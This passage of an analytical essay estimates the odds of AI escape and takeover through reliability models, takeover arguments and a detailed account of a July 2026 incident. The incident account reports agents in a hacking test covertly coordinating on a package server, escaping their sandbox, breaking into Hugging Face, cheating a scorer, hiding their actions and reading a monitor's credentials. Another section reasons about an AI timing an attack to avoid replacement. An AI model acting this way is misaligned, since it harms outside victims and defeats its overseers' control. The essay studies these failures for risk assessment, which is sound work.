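Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI that completes a day's work 50% of the time completes two days' work 25% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

You would see a constant hazard rate if a task were a long series of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. Ord thought this suggested that the AIs weren't very good at recovering from their mistakes. If that holds for escapes, the 37% figure for a hundred steps is a better guide than the 99% figure.

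He changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible model to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, now thinks that the chance of failure per minute usually falls as the task continues. The new model has a second number, k, which is 1 when the hazard rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. For AI systems k is about 0.6, and for people it is about 0.37. The formula becomes

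P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. The table compares both versions with METR's values. The GPT-5 values come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the two right-hand columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | With a constant hazard rate | With k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
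| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |

Ord's original model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well and Opus 4.6 badly. But the measured 80% horizon depends heavily on the curve METR uses. Its standard curve can't easily fit a capable model that sometimes fails very easy tasks, so a few such failures pull the 80% horizon down. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Other reasonable curves also raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both changes occurred in full, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be more than a quarter, not far from the third that Ord's model predicts.

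The newer model predicts higher success rates on long tasks than a constant hazard rate does, and lower ones on short tasks. With a k of 0.6, an AI would succeed 20% of the time on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 6%. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, it would succeed 84% of the time instead of 93%.

A falling hazard rate doesn't prove that AIs recover well from mistakes, though. Ord had already pointed out in the first paper that a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, because the attempts that last longest are mostly on the easy tasks.

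The 99% horizon would be more relevant than either of these to the claim that an escape must be free of faults, but the data barely constrain it. Ord notes that the model with k fits the data about as well as METR's standard curve, yet predicts a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

#### Problems with the measuring stick

Two reanalyses question the link between a task's length and its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in ability could also move horizons in this range a long way, including GPT-5's 25 minutes. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* lets tasks of the same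 length differ in difficulty, unlike METR's model, and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

METR has also changed its tasks, and its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% when it introduced a larger set in January (METR, 2026). The horizons still have some use, but they should not be put directly into the formula as s.

### Retries that aren't independent

METR runs each task several times, and its data also show that retrying doesn't help much if the model can't do the task at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

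This weakens the reply based on retries. Suppose again that s is 1% and d is 4%, but that the 1% is an average over two possibilities: a 10% chance that the AI has an approach that can work, in which case each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a 90% chance that it will never succeed. The chance of eventual success then falls from 20% to 7%. In the extreme case, where one AI in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, retries add nothing and the chance stays at 1%.

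But the AI in METR's tests didn't learn from its failures between runs. An escaping AI might change its approach, and the developer might replace it with a better model that can do the tasks the old one always failed. A critic who relies on the AI failing repeatedly has to assume that neither happens.

### Newer results, and real work

After adding much longer tasks, METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

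The models did worse when success was hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

To escape, an AI would probably need to be able both to copy itself and to stay hidden. It can easily check whether its copy is running on another machine, but it would find it much harder to check whether a security team has noticed something and is quietly watching. METR's longest time horizons may therefore be a fair guide to whether an AI could copy itself but a poor guide to whether it could stay hidden.

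Figures from inside OpenAI also look less impressive than the tests. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models but only 25% for writing the software that runs them, which is close to what a self-copying AI would have to get working. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the rise isn't a clean measure of progress.

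*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post on Ramez Naam's blog, argues from this kind of data that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. It says the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. This is good evidence against treating a one-week horizon as a week of dependable work. It's weaker evidence that an escape would fail permanently, since an agent that fails 54% of its short tasks may still be able to retry them.

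### How long does another nine take?

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, says that each further nine takes the same amount of work as the one before, and that Tesla added two or three while he was there. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine. If dangerous plans need four or five, impressive demonstrations could come many years before a system that can carry one out.

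Ord's original model gives a similar result with different dates. Under a constant hazard rate, each nine of reliability after the second divides the time horizon by ten. At the old doubling time of seven months, AI needs about two years to regain that factor of ten. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it needs about one year. Ord no longer believes this model, and under the newer one high reliability takes longer. So the critic can reasonably expect a delay, but probably not one as long as Tesla's.

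An AI can also get some of its nines of reliability from retries, as in the hundred-step example. A self-driving car can't undo a collision by retrying, which may be part of why self-driving cars took so long to develop.

### The gap between escaping and winning

The critics' case allows for some AIs escaping. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal distinguishes the ability an AI needs to escape and try to attack humanity from the ability it needs to win. titotal thinks the second threshold is far higher, so people would see huge numbers of systems that can escape but can't win. The earliest, buggiest versions would be the first to attack.

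AGI will be worst at things nobody built it to do, titotal argues, because nobody will have corrected its mistakes there. For example, nobody would fix the geopolitical mistakes of a system built to design paperclips. A takeover would also include steps with no practice data, such as running a secret worldwide conspiracy, and titotal expects the AI to have to gamble on those. One reply is that companies will want AIs that can plan, persuade people, defend computer networks and manage large organisations, and these skills cover a good part of what a takeover needs.

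Failed attacks then make later ones harder. titotal imagines a flawed AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it, and expects this to bring regulation, research and much closer monitoring. In the formula, every visible failure lowers s and raises d for the systems that come after. If the task gets harder faster than AIs get better at it, none of them ever wins. (Ten million deaths would already count as a catastrophe by Sotala's definition, so this is a comforting story only about extinction or a permanent takeover.)

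A failure serves as a warning only if people notice it and act on it. Nobody would notice a transfer that broke off at night. It would take something like an attack on a hospital to get everyone's attention, and by then the AI may have learned a good deal from its unnoticed failures.

#### Trial and error in the physical world

*Contra EY* cites the history of inventions as evidence for a large gap. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to get from a first working example to sinking a warship. The post also lists much faster projects, such as a fighter jet that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, but says they relied on decades of earlier work. Until an AI has its own robots and supply chains, it would need people to run its experiments and maintain its machines. The post predicts that replacing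 those people would take at least 30 years.

The 30-year figure is a guess based on a handful of human inventions, some of which were delayed by a lack of money or interest as much as by the need for experiments. It is weaker than the general point that thinking alone cannot tell an AI everything about a physical system nobody has measured.

These failures might not be final, however. A laboratory that gets a disappointing result from an unusual order has no particular reason to suspect an AI. The failures hurt the AI by delaying its plan. If people have a 10% chance of discovering the plan each year, it has a 73% chance of staying secret for 3 years but only a 4% chance for 30.

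### Waiting instead of failing

People who replied to titotal argued that the gap between the thresholds might be short. One of them pointed to Go, where programs went from beating some good players to clearly beating the best within months. titotal answered that a Go program can play against itself at machine speed, and that self-driving cars, which have to deal with rare events in the real world, took far longer than people expected. Cars seem the better comparison for a takeover, though perhaps not for any hacking it involves.

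The gap in calendar time also depends on how fast AI improves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the use of AI in Anthropic's research explains most of the increase. At double the speed, a gap that would have lasted four years would last two. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on the judgement that a takeover requires could be slower.

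The more troubling reply is that a capable AI would know its own weaknesses. In the discussion's example, an AI that can't do a backflip would avoid plans that need one, or would first get people to train it to do one. Such an AI would wait until it expected to succeed, so people would see few of the early failures that titotal is counting on.

Waiting has a cost, because the developer may retrain or replace the AI in the meantime. Suppose an AI that acts now has an s of 1% and a d of 50%, so its chance is 2%. If it waits a year, s will be 20%, which would raise its chance to 29%. With a 10% chance of replacement each month, it has a 28% chance of lasting the year, so waiting gives it about 8% overall. With a 30% chance each month, waiting gives it only 0.4%, and it does better to act at once. (These numbers are invented.)

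titotal relies on something like the second case. As in Sotala's scenario of desperate AIs, fear of a stronger rival makes some attack early, and they give the rest away. This seems plausible for an AI that expects to be obsolete within months, as most models now are. But it requires the AI to care about winning itself. An AI that expected its successor to want the same things could happily leave the job to it.

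### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky applies the engineering critic's argument to the people building AI. They can practise safety methods on weak models and fix the ones that fail. At some point they will run a system able to kill everyone. If their methods fail on that system, nobody will be left to correct them, so the methods have to work on the first critical try. He expects some problems to appear only at that level of ability, which would make the earlier practice less useful than it looks.

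The retry formula also covers this case. Let s now be the chance that the developers make a system safe, and d the chance of a failure they can't recover from. With weak models, d is close to zero, so the developers can keep trying until they succeed. With the critical system, every failure is final, so their chance of success is s.

The critic and Yudkowsky both expect first tries to go badly, but they disagree about which side can recover from a failure. A weak AI at an attentive company probably gets few second chances, while the company gets plenty. Their positions are reversed if the AI is strong enough to win.

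Someone replied to titotal that surviving a failed AI doesn't settle anything, because people will go on to build a stronger one. titotal answered that the failures change what the stronger one has to face. If abilities grow gradually and AIs attack before they are ready, developers will get to practise against systems almost strong enough to win, and the critical try won't be very different from the one before it. If AIs wait until they expect to succeed, developers never get that practice, so the most dangerous AI for them is one that is good at judging when it would fail.

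## Checking the chain against the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An *agent* is an AI model that can run commands and use other software over many steps.) The incident is a good one for testing a list of conditions because it counts as an escape and because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of it.

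If the incident happened even though a condition failed, it didn't need that condition. Any condition that held is clearly possible, which matters to anyone who had given it a 1% chance. But we can't tell from a single incident how often a condition holds, and published incidents are a skewed sample because they leave out escapes that nobody noticed.

It's best to write down the list of conditions before reading about the event, because it is easy to reword a condition afterwards to make it fit. Two lists already exist, the engineering critic's (no crash, no deadlock, no corrupted data, nobody notices) and the six lines of the fault tree.

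### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the *flag*. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package server that could reach the internet to download packages.

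In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, so the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and in late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server.

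The server went down on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials already exposed online and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

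The table lists the main failures, based on the two companies' accounts.

| Date | What failed | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI describes none, and the activity continued |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained control of the package server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff investigated and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
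| 4–5 July | The server went down under the agents' traffic | Monitoring, then incident responders | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Agents got out again after the restart | Apparently nobody at OpenAI until 19 July | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and told the police and the public |
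| 19 July | Agents took over an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents had carried out the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes how the two companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which showed that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

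Hugging Face responded fairly quickly, but other companies' safeguards got in the way. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and the commercial models they tried first refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to an openly available Chinese model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

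### Scoring the two lists

The critic's list does badly. There was a crash, and it didn't prevent the break-in. People noticed, several times, and that didn't prevent it either. The agents also got in each other's way, which is a relative of deadlock. In one message, an agent complained that another group's programs were blocking its queue and ignoring requests to pause. (The published accounts don't say much about corrupted data.)

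According to Forlini, most of the actions Hugging Face recorded failed, but together they gradually opened a path. In the retry formula, s was low for a typical action and d was close to zero. Someone could have correctly expected the agents to make many mistakes and wrongly inferred from this that they wouldn't get in.

The fault tree gives a more mixed result.

| Condition | Did it hold? | Evidence |
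|---|---|---|
| An AI tries to act outside its permissions | Yes | Agents used a forbidden message board and attacked other systems |
| It gets out | Yes | Agents reached the internet and Hugging Face |
| It keeps running for as long as its plan needs | Partly | The activity resumed after an outage, but many runs ended on 12 July |
| Nobody able to stop it does so in time | Partly | OpenAI missed chances to prevent the break-in, but both companies eventually contained the agents |
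| It gains the means to do enormous harm | No | Agents took credentials, code and a limited amount of private data |
| The world fails to contain the harm or recover | No | Both companies recovered |

How much this should change someone's estimate depends on which conditions they doubted. Suppose a critic had given the first two conditions 20% each and now gives them 90% each. If nothing else changes, the critic's estimate of a catastrophe rises about twentyfold. A critic who already gave both 90% and doubted the last two conditions has little reason to change their estimate.

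### Several people noticed

The fourth condition deserves the most attention, because OpenAI had three chances to act before the break-in.

The first was in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The second was on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff let the run continue. The third was on 5 July, when responders discovered that the agents had taken over the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response at that point didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although its on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

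So the information existed inside the company, but the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations didn't have it. It would have been more useful to estimate how often somebody notices, understands what they are seeing, and has both the authority and the inclination to stop an expensive run than to estimate how often nobody notices. All of those conditions are presumably met a lot less often than the first one alone.

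These lapses shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence about OpenAI, since they probably share causes. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear in all three cases. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing. But the intruders at Hugging Face also did most of their damage over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day.

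OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, which made the incident much easier for them to detect. An alert also did reach staff on 27 June, but it didn't stop anything. The more important change may be a new rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

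#### OpenAI's lesson about independent controls

The package server was a common cause of several failures. The agents used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. An analyst who listed "agents can't communicate", "agents can't reach the internet" and "agents can't get administrator access" as three independent safeguards would have been wrong, because all three depended on this server.

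OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent, overlapping controls, spread across preventing attacks, detecting them and limiting the damage. For example, it now has separate layers of network isolation around each high-risk sandbox and around the whole cluster, so that a break-in at one layer shouldn't open the other.

Detection can also share weaknesses with prevention. On 19 July, the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI doesn't say that the agents used them. But a monitoring tool isn't independent of the systems it watches if an intruder can find its credentials there.

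### A crash that bought two days

The outage of 4 July is close to what the engineering critic predicts. The agents sent so much traffic through the server that it stopped working, which drew attention to them. OpenAI responded by taking the server offline, removing the shared credential from new research workloads, and reporting the weakness to the software's developer. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect.

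The failure delayed the agents by a couple of days but didn't stop them. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and the agents got through it to the internet about 47 hours later, within a day of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI had repaired the weakness it knew about, but the agents found another in the same server. The cause of the attempts hadn't changed, since the agents were still highly persistent and still had tasks they couldn't solve.

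The main model seems to have kept the habit of looking for a message board after the board was wiped. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI's review found that, in rare cases, agents had learned during training to use improvised channels, and that the training had rewarded this.

Later attempts also benefited from what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material from the earlier attack still in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access. A developer that wants to stop an attack for good therefore has to clean up very thoroughly after it.

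Shutting everything down also took time. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used the main model's family, but it then found another version running on 29 July.

### METR and Redwood's investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

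Their two main sources were a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

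OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about an automated scorer, although OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that they were after the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Some agents continued it for days after they had an answer that would have passed.

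This fits titotal's picture of early AIs that attack too soon and reveal themselves. The agents were good at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether it was worth doing. They gave developers a warning that a more patient system might not have given.

The agents' choices were also strongly correlated. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though many had recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. Some refused, and a few tried to stop a transfer of private data, but the attack continued because hundreds of others carried on. A hopeful critic therefore can't rely on an occasional well-behaved copy to stop the rest.

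#### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues are frank about the limits of their investigation. OpenAI restricted it to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the observation in May and the alert of 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess the safeguards, OpenAI's response, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. They also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but say they stand by their conclusions.

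The transcripts were too long for people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the analysis. The investigators caught the model making errors and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that agents had falsified as experiments.

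The broad findings still seem solid, since the number of messages and the break-in don't depend on an AI's summary. The account of the agents' motives calls for a bit more caution.

### A test with most of the safeguards off

The critic can fairly say that OpenAI had made this escape easier than usual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests so that the test could measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. It also wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these evaluations, although it did for many of its training runs.

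OpenAI says its production safeguards would have made a large difference. Adding the instructions and software used in its public products can reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own tests, which it ran after it knew what to look for.

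With enough agents, some would still misbehave even after a hundredfold reduction. If 4% of an illustrative 30,000 agents misbehaved, that would be 1,200, and the reduction would leave 12. Twelve agents might never have found each other, and would surely have achieved less. But it took only one agent to start the main message board and one to find the Hugging Face credentials.

Developers will also keep running tests like this, because they need to know what a model can do without its filters. The newest and most capable models may therefore run part of the time in the setting with the fewest safeguards. An estimate based only on the safeguards on public products would leave this out.

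The agents' aims were also narrow. The security researcher Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that, for the agent, the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive cloud command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that others download.

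The incident was still far from a catastrophe. OpenAI's account doesn't include any agent copying its own model to an outside server, so the models were still running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could turn them off. The agents didn't try to hurt anyone, and nothing suggests they had a way to kill large numbers of people or take control of a country. Some people doubt those later steps in particular. Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who complains that warnings about AI and biological weapons leave too much to the imagination and asks for a biologist to explain how it would work, which the Hugging Face incident doesn't show.

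### Was it a rare confluence of events?

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three of them: impossible tasks in the test, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that led models away from their goals. If the three were independent and rare, multiplying their probabilities would give a small number, and we could infer little about the future from the incident.

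None of them looks very rare. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators think 30 to 40% are impossible. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. Agents set up message boards in at least four places between May and July, two of them on the same day.

The ingredients weren't independent either. An agent with an impossible task keeps trying, and the longer it tries, the more likely it is to explore its surroundings and find the board. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the board, so each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as each of the others. Once OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks on a shared server, the third ingredient was quite likely to follow.

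Whether an event is "rare" also depends on whether you count per agent or per evaluation. Suppose, again for illustration, that only one agent in 10,000 would ever think of starting a message board. In an evaluation with 30,000 agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one would.

OpenAI's agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, in unrelated work, and OpenAI said in its July updates that agents had accessed a few outside accounts during other evaluations. Willison notes that in May OpenAI agents also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, and that the company didn't disclose the attack at the time. OpenAI says that every current frontier language model, including those from other companies, sometimes cheats to score well, and that many models from outside OpenAI will soon be about as capable as the ones in the incident.

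The word "unexpected" is accurate for the leaders who restarted the evaluations, but less accurate for the staff who had seen the message board in May and June. OpenAI partly concedes this when it says some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI has a better defence in the scale of the incident. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company does seem to have been new, and the exact sequence of events would have looked absurd in advance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the technology newsletter Platformer, thought people would have dismissed the same story as too on the nose if someone had posted it as fiction. But any detailed history is improbable beforehand, so the probability of the exact sequence is the wrong one to estimate. If the agents hadn't found those credentials on 10 July, they might have found another way in, or another target.

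### How far towards a takeover?

Cotra published a personal assessment in the same week as the joint report. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the earlier cases, a single agent typically edited a test so it would pass or opened an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scoring and hide what they had done.

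The 50% is a distance and shouldn't be used as a probability in a calculation. Cotra compares how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were, how far ahead they planned and how much they deceived. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that frontier agents will probably be capable of this within six months. The agents might then weaken monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company hands more and more of its work to the agents. By the time governments and armies depend on the same systems, the group could be in a position to take power.

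This is also a chain of conditions, and it should be assessed in the same way as the critic's. The steps are far from independent, because agents that had already disabled the monitoring would find it much easier to recruit newer models. The July incident is good evidence about the first step, because agents cooperated in secret, took over internal systems and came back after a partial clean-up. It's much weaker evidence about the last steps, which depend on how much governments hand over to AI and how they react when something goes wrong.

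One reader asked Cotra how a takeover would happen, listed possibilities such as a robot coup and biological or nuclear weapons, and thought most would be out of reach in the next six months. Cotra later added an explanation to the essay. Another reader thought the six months applied only to the hidden operation. That reading seems right, and it makes the claim much easier to defend.

Another reader doubted that "rogue" was the right word, arguing that the systems were trying very hard to finish a task and that secrecy and cooperation helped them do it. This describes the agents' motives well, but it's only mildly reassuring, because the agents still broke into Hugging Face.

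A commenter elsewhere made the more practical objection that OpenAI could have prevented the incident at small to moderate cost by running the tests on machines with no outside connection. That would have closed this route, but OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced developers in the world, didn't do it. An estimate has to use the precautions that companies are likely to take, which may be worse than the ones they could afford.

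The same commenter said that current models can't break out by some magical method nobody has thought of. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to the word "magic" in these arguments. It notes that people said AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means. That is a good reason not to dismiss a step just because it sounds fantastic, but it doesn't make any particular step probable. Cotra's later steps still need their own evidence.

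## Combining the numbers into an estimate

The product of the conditions' probabilities is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. It could apply to one AI system or to every system in the world, and a single figure can hide a lot of uncertainty about the probabilities used to calculate it. Three published estimates show both problems.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will take power from people and so destroy humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Open Philanthropy also paid for a 2023 review by 21 *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

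The table gives Carlsmith's figures, the superforecasters' medians, and the figures of two reviewers near the extremes, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
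| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
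| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **Product** | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. The true risk could still be below 5%, since any of the six probabilities could be too high. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

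In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises. Small changes could account for the increase, since raising the first five from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product. Readers therefore can't tell whether he had changed his mind about how soon AI would arrive, about how hard it would be to control, or a little about every premise.

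### Where the reviewers disagree

The twelve reviewers' totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, but their disagreement is fairly concentrated in a few factors. Thorstad's total is tiny because he put two factors at 0.1% and 0.5%. If he replaced both with Carlsmith's 40%, his total would rise 32,000-fold, to 0.7%. He remains unconvinced. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that nobody has adequately defended the claim behind the third premise, that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power is useful for almost anything. A defense of that claim would be more likely to change his mind than an argument about timelines.

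The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and substituting only those numbers would double his product. They gave the last three much lower probabilities, so their overall product is about 1/25 of his. They differed most from him on whether a trillion dollars' worth of damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. Their view is close to that of the engineering critic, who accepts that AIs might misbehave badly but doubts that this would lead to a permanent loss of power.

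(The superforecasters' product of 0.2% and their overall 1% differ probably because each figure is a separate median. The person in the middle on one question needn't be in the middle on the next, so the product of the medians doesn't have to match anybody's view.)

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 21 percentage points above the product of his premises. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and an overall estimate can also cover routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Giving both numbers is a good habit because it shows how much of the overall estimate comes from the premises and how much comes from elsewhere.

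### Ten factors for transformative AI

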